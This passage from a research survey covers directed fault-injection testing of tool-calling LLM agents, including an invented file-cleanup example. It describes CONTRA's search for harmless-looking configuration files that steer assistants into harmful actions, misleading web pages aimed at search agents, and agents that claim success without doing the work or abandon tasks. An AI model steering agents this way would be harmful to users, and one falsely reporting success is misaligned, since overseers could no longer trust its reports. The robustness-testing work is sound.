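The most detailed fault-injection study is *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, by Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026). Their injector sits between an agent and its tools and can alter a result, return an error, or delay or withhold a response. To get a realistic mixture of faults, they classified 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from public tool repositories, then drew faults at random in the reported proportions. They ran 25 tasks with two open-weight models, three agent frameworks, three test conditions and three random seeds, for a total of 1,350 runs. Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than the one with 20 billion.

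Other studies place faults by rule. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses 30 tasks and nine fault types, and runs each task once with each fault that suits it. The fault occurs on the first matching call to a chosen tool. *When Tools Fail* (2026) can attach a fault to whichever of several equivalent tools the agent picks first, so the agent can't avoid it by choosing another. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) samples seven fault types at each eligible step, with an intensity between 0 and 0.5. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) covers ten fault types in 275 runs and matches faulty runs with fault-free runs on the same input.

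None of these studies uses the result of one run to choose the faults for the next, so none is a search aimed at an outcome. A tester looking for common failures may not need such a search, since random faults already did a lot of damage in the tests by Iannillo and colleagues. Rare failures late in a run are harder to find with random faults. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), 42.1% of the faults occurred at the first or second step, and the median fault occurred at step 3, although the reference solutions had a median of seven calls. Deletions and payments often come near the end of a task, where faults timed like these would rarely disturb the agent.

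### Aimed searches without ordinary faults

The published search closest to the one proposed here changes an agent's configuration instead of injecting faults. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) studies personal assistants whose behaviour depends on editable files, such as notes about the user or a list of regular tasks. It searches for harmless-looking versions of these files that lead the assistant to take a chosen harmful action without being told to. One target, for a skill that controls a loudspeaker, was raising the volume to an unsafe level.

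The search picks an earlier configuration, has language models write five variants that each change one file, and runs each variant with simulated tools. A judge then rates the run, and the search computes a score:

```
score = log P * s
```

P is the judge's probability that the action occurred, and s is a safety rating from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). The score is at most 0, and higher scores are meant to be nearer the target. The rule for selecting among earlier configurations serves as a power schedule. It spreads one fifth of the selection probability evenly over all of them and divides the rest by weights that favour high scores. A configuration 5 points below the best gets about 14% of the best one's weight.

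CONTRA reached 39.2% of 1,590 target actions, trying at most 125 configurations for each. Successful searches took an average of eight iterations out of a possible 25. A search can therefore reach chosen agent actions within a hundred or so runs, but it's unclear how much the score helped, because 125 varied attempts might have reached many of the same actions without it.

In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) disturb the environment by evolving strategies for misleading search agents with false web documents. They count a strategy as successful if the agent adopts the false content or falls into a kind of paralysis. Paralysis resembles an abandoned task, but deliberately deceptive text is a different disturbance from an ordinary timeout or an outdated record.

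Three other tools use parts of the method, but none aims ordinary tool faults at a chosen outcome. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) presents a fuzzer that alters an agent's stored memory or the user's query and can keep the altered versions as seeds. *FLARE* (2026) fuzzes multi-agent systems but rewards new behaviour, as VeriGrey does. *CART* (2026) describes prompt-based testing that concentrates on categories where a model has recently failed, and one of its strategies tests whether agents take irreversible actions.

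### Checking the outcome and seeing it approach

The first premise is well supported when the outcome leaves a record, such as a deletion in the tool log. For abandonment, the tester also has to know that the agent could have finished. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* solves this by giving every task an alternative way to complete it. *Bench2Robust* (2026) includes a scenario that blocks every workable tool, so an agent that reports failure there hasn't abandoned its task.

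Language-model judges are a weaker check. In 27 of Iannillo and colleagues' 450 runs under faults, the judge gave a reasonable mark for completing the task but a very low one for using suitable tools. In 17 of those 27, the agent called no tools, so no fault could have affected it. A fuzzer that relied on the completion mark would record that the agent had coped with the faults.

Support for a graded signal is more mixed and depends on the target. An agent usually has to take several steps before it deletes something without a backup, and a program can count those steps, but an agent can abandon a task in a single message. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) examined 808 failures after temporary tool errors. In 380 of them, the agent made no further call and often told the user to try again later. If nothing happens between the error and the decision to give up, a program can't tell which of the runs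 that continue came closer to abandonment.

Tests for harmful actions provide some evidence of near misses. Ma and colleagues found that in 14% of the traces from ASEval tests that never triggered the targeted harm, the agent did something else unsafe. However, other unsafe behaviour isn't necessarily a step toward the target. A search can also stop getting useful feedback. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) searches for environments in which robots fail. Rewarding only improvements on the worst case found so far gave sparse and often tied scores. When no new environment improved on the old ones, the search restarted from one with a high failure rate.

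### Whether similar faults have similar effects

Results conflict on the third premise. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) varied disturbances in a grid game played by five language models. More disturbance didn't always worsen results, and the pattern differed between models. Added noise sometimes helped because it changed how the agent explored. Yet simple statistical models could predict from the disturbances whether an agent would win. This suggests a fuzzer could learn which disturbances are generally harmful but might often be wrong about the effect of a small change.

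Failures of other learned systems are partly clustered. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) found both groups of neighbouring failures and isolated ones. Starting from a known failure helps to find the rest of its group but doesn't help to find isolated failures.

For tool faults, the type of fault probably matters more than its exact timing. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested a program that repeats failed calls. The program raised the weakest agent's success rate under timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%, but under stale data that agent still succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten. An agent can see that a call timed out, but not that data is stale. According to the software page *agentchaos sdk* (2026), empty and cut-off responses also did more harm than faults that looked more severe, because they spread through a run unnoticed. A fuzzer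 should therefore treat replacing an error with stale data as a large change, and moving the same fault by one step as a small one.

The fuzzer also has to check that the planned faults occurred. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a missing tool took effect in only 71% of trials and a changed data format in only 74%, because the agent didn't always call the affected tool. Two runs of the same schedule can therefore contain different faults. AgentCheck reduces unwanted variation by replaying recorded tool responses until the agent does something different from the recorded run.

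### How many runs a ranking needs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether one schedule causes an outcome more often than another. The next table gives the approximate number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none.

| Outcome rates to tell apart | Runs of each schedule |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
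| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |

Published studies usually make far fewer runs. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), which corrupts a model's weights instead of its tools, reports 6,814 runs in all but only 15 to 25 faulty runs per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Each of those runs produces an average score for the agent, but a fuzzer compares schedules on a single task, where chance matters much more.

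*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring this problem with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. The same measure can be applied to fault schedules. For two schedules with outcome rates of 10% and 20%, the correlation is only about 2%, so nearly all the variation between single runs is chance. The share that comes from differences between the schedules rises to 17% for averages of ten runs and 80% for averages of 200.

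A fuzzer can tolerate more ranking mistakes than a tester who wants to publish a comparison, because a wrong ranking wastes some runs but the fuzzer can correct it later. With ten runs each, the schedule with a 20% hit rate would get more hits than the schedule with a 10% hit rate 62% of the time, fewer 16% of the time, and equally many 21% of the time. With only one run each, the two would tie 74% of the time, which would give the fuzzer almost no information for ranking them.

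A graded signal greatly reduces the number of runs needed to rank schedules. Suppose two schedules cause the agent to put a folder in the trash without a backup in 10% and 50% of runs, and one in ten of those runs ends in the deletion. The deletion rates are then 1% and 5%, and telling them apart takes about 280 runs of each schedule, while telling the trash rates apart takes 20. The fourth premise depends heavily on the second, because without a graded signal a fuzzer needs a great many runs to rank schedules by rare outcomes.

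### What the runs cost

Iannillo and colleagues' 1,350 runs took about 58 hours, or 2.6 minutes each, and judging them took another 18 hours. The runs used open-weight models on consumer hardware, so times and prices will differ for commercial models. A program fuzzer that executes 3,000 inputs a second can execute more than 450,000 in 2.6 minutes.

Comparing two schedules with 200 runs each would take about 17 hours if done one run at a time. Doing 100 runs at a time would take about ten minutes but the same amount of computing. With a budget of 1,350 runs, the fuzzer could test six schedules 200 times each or 135 schedules ten times each. The fuzzer would do better to try every schedule a few times and then give the promising ones more runs.

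CART uses Thompson sampling for a similar choice. For fault schedules, this method would keep a range of plausible outcome rates for each schedule, draw a rate at random from every range, and run the schedule with the highest draw. A schedule with few runs has a wide range, so it sometimes runs again even if its first results were poor. This suits agents better than AFLGo's annealing schedule, which gives no extra runs to a seed whose distance is uncertain.

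The fifth premise therefore holds for searches of hundreds or perhaps thousands of runs, but not for the millions of random changes that AFL can try.

### A constructed example

The following example is invented, including all its results. A file-cleanup agent has to remove an old project folder in six steps:

1. List the files.
2. Read the activity log.
3. Back up the folder.
4. Read the backup status.
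5. Move the folder to the trash.
6. Empty the trash.

The tester can inject a tool error, a delay or stale data at any step, and each fault affects one call. The target outcome is that the agent permanently deletes the folder without a backup. Even with at most one fault per step, there are 4,095 possible schedules. Running each one five times would take about 37 days at 2.6 minutes a run.

Three events lead to the target: the backup call fails, the agent moves the folder to the trash without a backup, and it empties the trash without one. The distance of a run is the number of these events still missing at its nearest point. The fuzzer averages this over five runs and makes 2^(3 − distance) new schedules from each seed, rounded to a whole number. In the first round it has three seeds:

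| Seed | What happens | Distance | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at step 3 | The agent repeats the backup, which works | 2.0 | 2 |
| Delay at step 3 | The agent waits until the backup finishes | 3.0 | 1 |
| Stale data at step 4 | The agent sees last week's status, but the new backup is good | 3.0 | 1 |

The fuzzer makes four new schedules by adding or replacing faults:

| New schedule | What happens | Distance | Decision |
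|---|---|---|---|
| Error at 3, stale data at 4 | Three runs repeat the backup at once. Two move the folder to the trash, check again and then back it up | 1.6 | Keep |
| Error at 3, delay at 5 | The agent repeats the backup | 2.0 | Discard |
| Stale data at 2 | The backup works | 3.0 | Discard |
| Error at 6 | The fuzzer doesn't run it | – | Reject |

The fuzzer rejects the last schedule because the schedule can't reach the target, which is also why Beacon stops a run. With no fault in the first five steps, the agent always has a good backup by step 6, and an error at that step can only delay the deletion.

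In the second round, the kept schedule has an energy of 3 and the older seeds keep theirs, which gives seven new schedules. One of them also returns stale data the second time the agent checks the backup. The agent then believes the failed backup worked, and in three of five runs it empties the trash. In the other two it repeats the backup, so the average distance is 0.8. The search has used 65 runs, which would take under three hours.

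Three hits in five runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so the tester would run the schedule again before reporting it. The example also favors the fuzzer. Stale data at step 4 was half of the harmful combination, but on its own it had the greatest possible distance. The fuzzer found the combination because the failed backup looked promising and a mutation happened to add the stale data.

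Now suppose the target is an abandoned task. The three events become a required call that fails or times out, an agent that goes on without a good result, and an agent that stops with the work undone. Some of the same schedules now have different distances:

| Schedule | Distance to deletion without backup | Distance to abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| Error at 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Delay at 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
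| Stale data at 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Error at 6 | rejected | 1.2 |
| Error at 3, stale data at 4 and at the second check | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The rejected schedule becomes one of the best. When emptying the trash fails, the agent retries in three runs, but in two it tells the user to try later and stops. Those two runs count as abandoned because a second attempt would have worked. The fuzzer therefore reaches its target in the first round.

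The schedule that deleted the folder also reaches the new target, because the agent claims success without making the required backup. The fuzzer can no longer stop a run early once a good backup exists, because the agent can still give up afterwards. The oracle must now check the final message as well as the end state.

### Errors in the distance and the judge

As with STELLAR, a search guided by a judge may favour cases the judge gets wrong. Nöther and colleagues found that their judge had counted an action as a success even though the user had explicitly authorised it, so they also required a safety rating of 3 or lower. The judge agreed with people on 98.5% of 200 trajectories, but agreement on a sample of ordinary cases doesn't measure how often a search will find the ones the judge gets wrong.

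Their search score still has a related weakness. If the judge is certain that the action occurred, log P is 0, so the score is 0 whatever the safety rating. A run in which the user approved the action can therefore get the best possible score and lead to many further attempts. Those attempts may help if the next variant leaves out the approval, but they may also keep producing approved actions.

In the constructed example, checking each hit against the backup store and the trash prevents false findings, but an inaccurate distance measurement can still waste runs.

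### The same failure again and again

In *DreamTest* (2026), which tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, a genetic search on a driving task returned an average of 36.8 failures per run, of which 33.0 were exact repeats. Simply ranking candidates by predicted risk found 12.2 new failures, compared with 3.8 for the genetic search. The genetic search did worst on this task with its more accurate predictor, because the predictor kept leading it back to the same group of failures.

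A fuzzer for agents could avoid exact repeats by recording the schedules it has tried. Variants of one failure are harder to recognise. The robot study preserves different kinds of failure by keeping its best environments in separate cells, based on how the robot's control model represents them. For the cleanup agent, a tester could group hits by the first wrong decision and reduce the energy of any group with several confirmed hits.

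### Why the search's failure rate is not the rate in use

An aimed search selects for harmful schedules, so the share of its runs that fail is a poor guide to how often users will see a failure. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) test a search agent by placing one unreliable web page among real results. They similarly caution that their failure rates describe susceptibility under controlled conditions and are not an estimate for deployed systems.

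A tester can correct for the choice of schedules with importance sampling, which weights each run by the probability of its schedule in real use divided by the probability of that schedule in the search. Suppose the schedule that led to the folder's deletion occurs in one of every 10,000 real runs but in half of the search's runs. Each run with that schedule gets a weight of 0.0002. If 60% of those runs end in the deletion, the schedule adds 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.0002 to the estimate, or six deletions per 100,000 real runs.

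This correction fails if the search misses some of the harmful schedules. Yang and colleagues explain that if a sampling method rarely produces failures that are fairly common in use, the few it does produce get very large weights, which make the estimate unstable. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits the weights by mixing ordinary samples with those from the failure-prone region. If a tenth of the runs use faults at their natural frequency, no weight can exceed 10.

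The larger obstacle is that the natural frequencies of faults may be unknown. Iannillo and colleagues' profile describes how often developers reported each kind of failure, not how often calls fail in operation. In that profile, 91.3% of failures are permanent, partly because people are more likely to report a problem that keeps occurring. Without better data on real faults, a tester can show that a failure is possible and how often it occurs under a given fault schedule, but can't say how often users will encounter it.

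### Targets that no run can reach

If the trash tool only deletes things that have a backup, the cleanup agent can't reach the first target. A search would then find no failures, and the tester might wrongly credit the agent for that.

SafeSearch filters its test cases with two checks on a baseline agent. Attainability requires that the agent can produce the harmful result when the search tool returns an unreliable page, and integrity requires that it doesn't produce that result with the normal tool. In a test case that passes both checks, the harmful result is possible and depends on the unreliable page.

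The attainability check is a poor fit for rare outcomes. If a schedule causes a deletion in one run out of 1,000, a short trial will almost always miss it, and the tester would discard a target that needs an aimed search. A better check would be to replay a handwritten sequence of tool calls that ends in the deletion. If the environment allows the sequence, the target is possible in principle, though this doesn't show that any agent would choose those calls. The integrity check carries over directly. If the agent also deletes the folder without any faults, the faults didn't cause the deletion.

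### Training on the faults found

Developers could also use the faults they find to train a more reliable agent. *SENTINEL* (2026) diagnoses an agent's failures, generates new tasks around them and trains the agent on those tasks. It reports that this improved the agent's results on a customer-service benchmark. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) changes the environment to break an assumption in an agent's strategy, then uses the resulting tasks for training. It targets an assumption instead of an outcome, but a fuzzer could use the same idea to propose seeds.

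Training against one outcome may make another more likely. In AgentRobustBench, training under randomly varied conditions reduced failures after temporary errors from 808 to 702. The published percentages imply that cases where the agent gave up fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong tool calls rose from 428 to about 460. Such persistence could be dangerous in an agent with destructive tools. After training an agent on faults that make it give up, a developer should therefore repeat the search for irreversible actions.

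Too many faults can also harm training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tools fail at random while a small model was learning. The model tolerated low failure rates, but when 10% of calls failed, it did clearly worse on a fault-free test because it had completed too few tasks to learn from. An aimed search selects faults because they make runs fail, so a developer would need to mix the faulty runs with many ordinary ones.

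The faults also become outdated as the agent improves. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) criticises training on errors collected in advance because they gradually stop matching the errors the current agent makes. A new search after each round of training would keep the faults current, but it would take hundreds more runs. The developer should also keep some groups of failures out of training for testing, since an agent that has learned not to rely on one stale backup report may still rely on a stale activity log.
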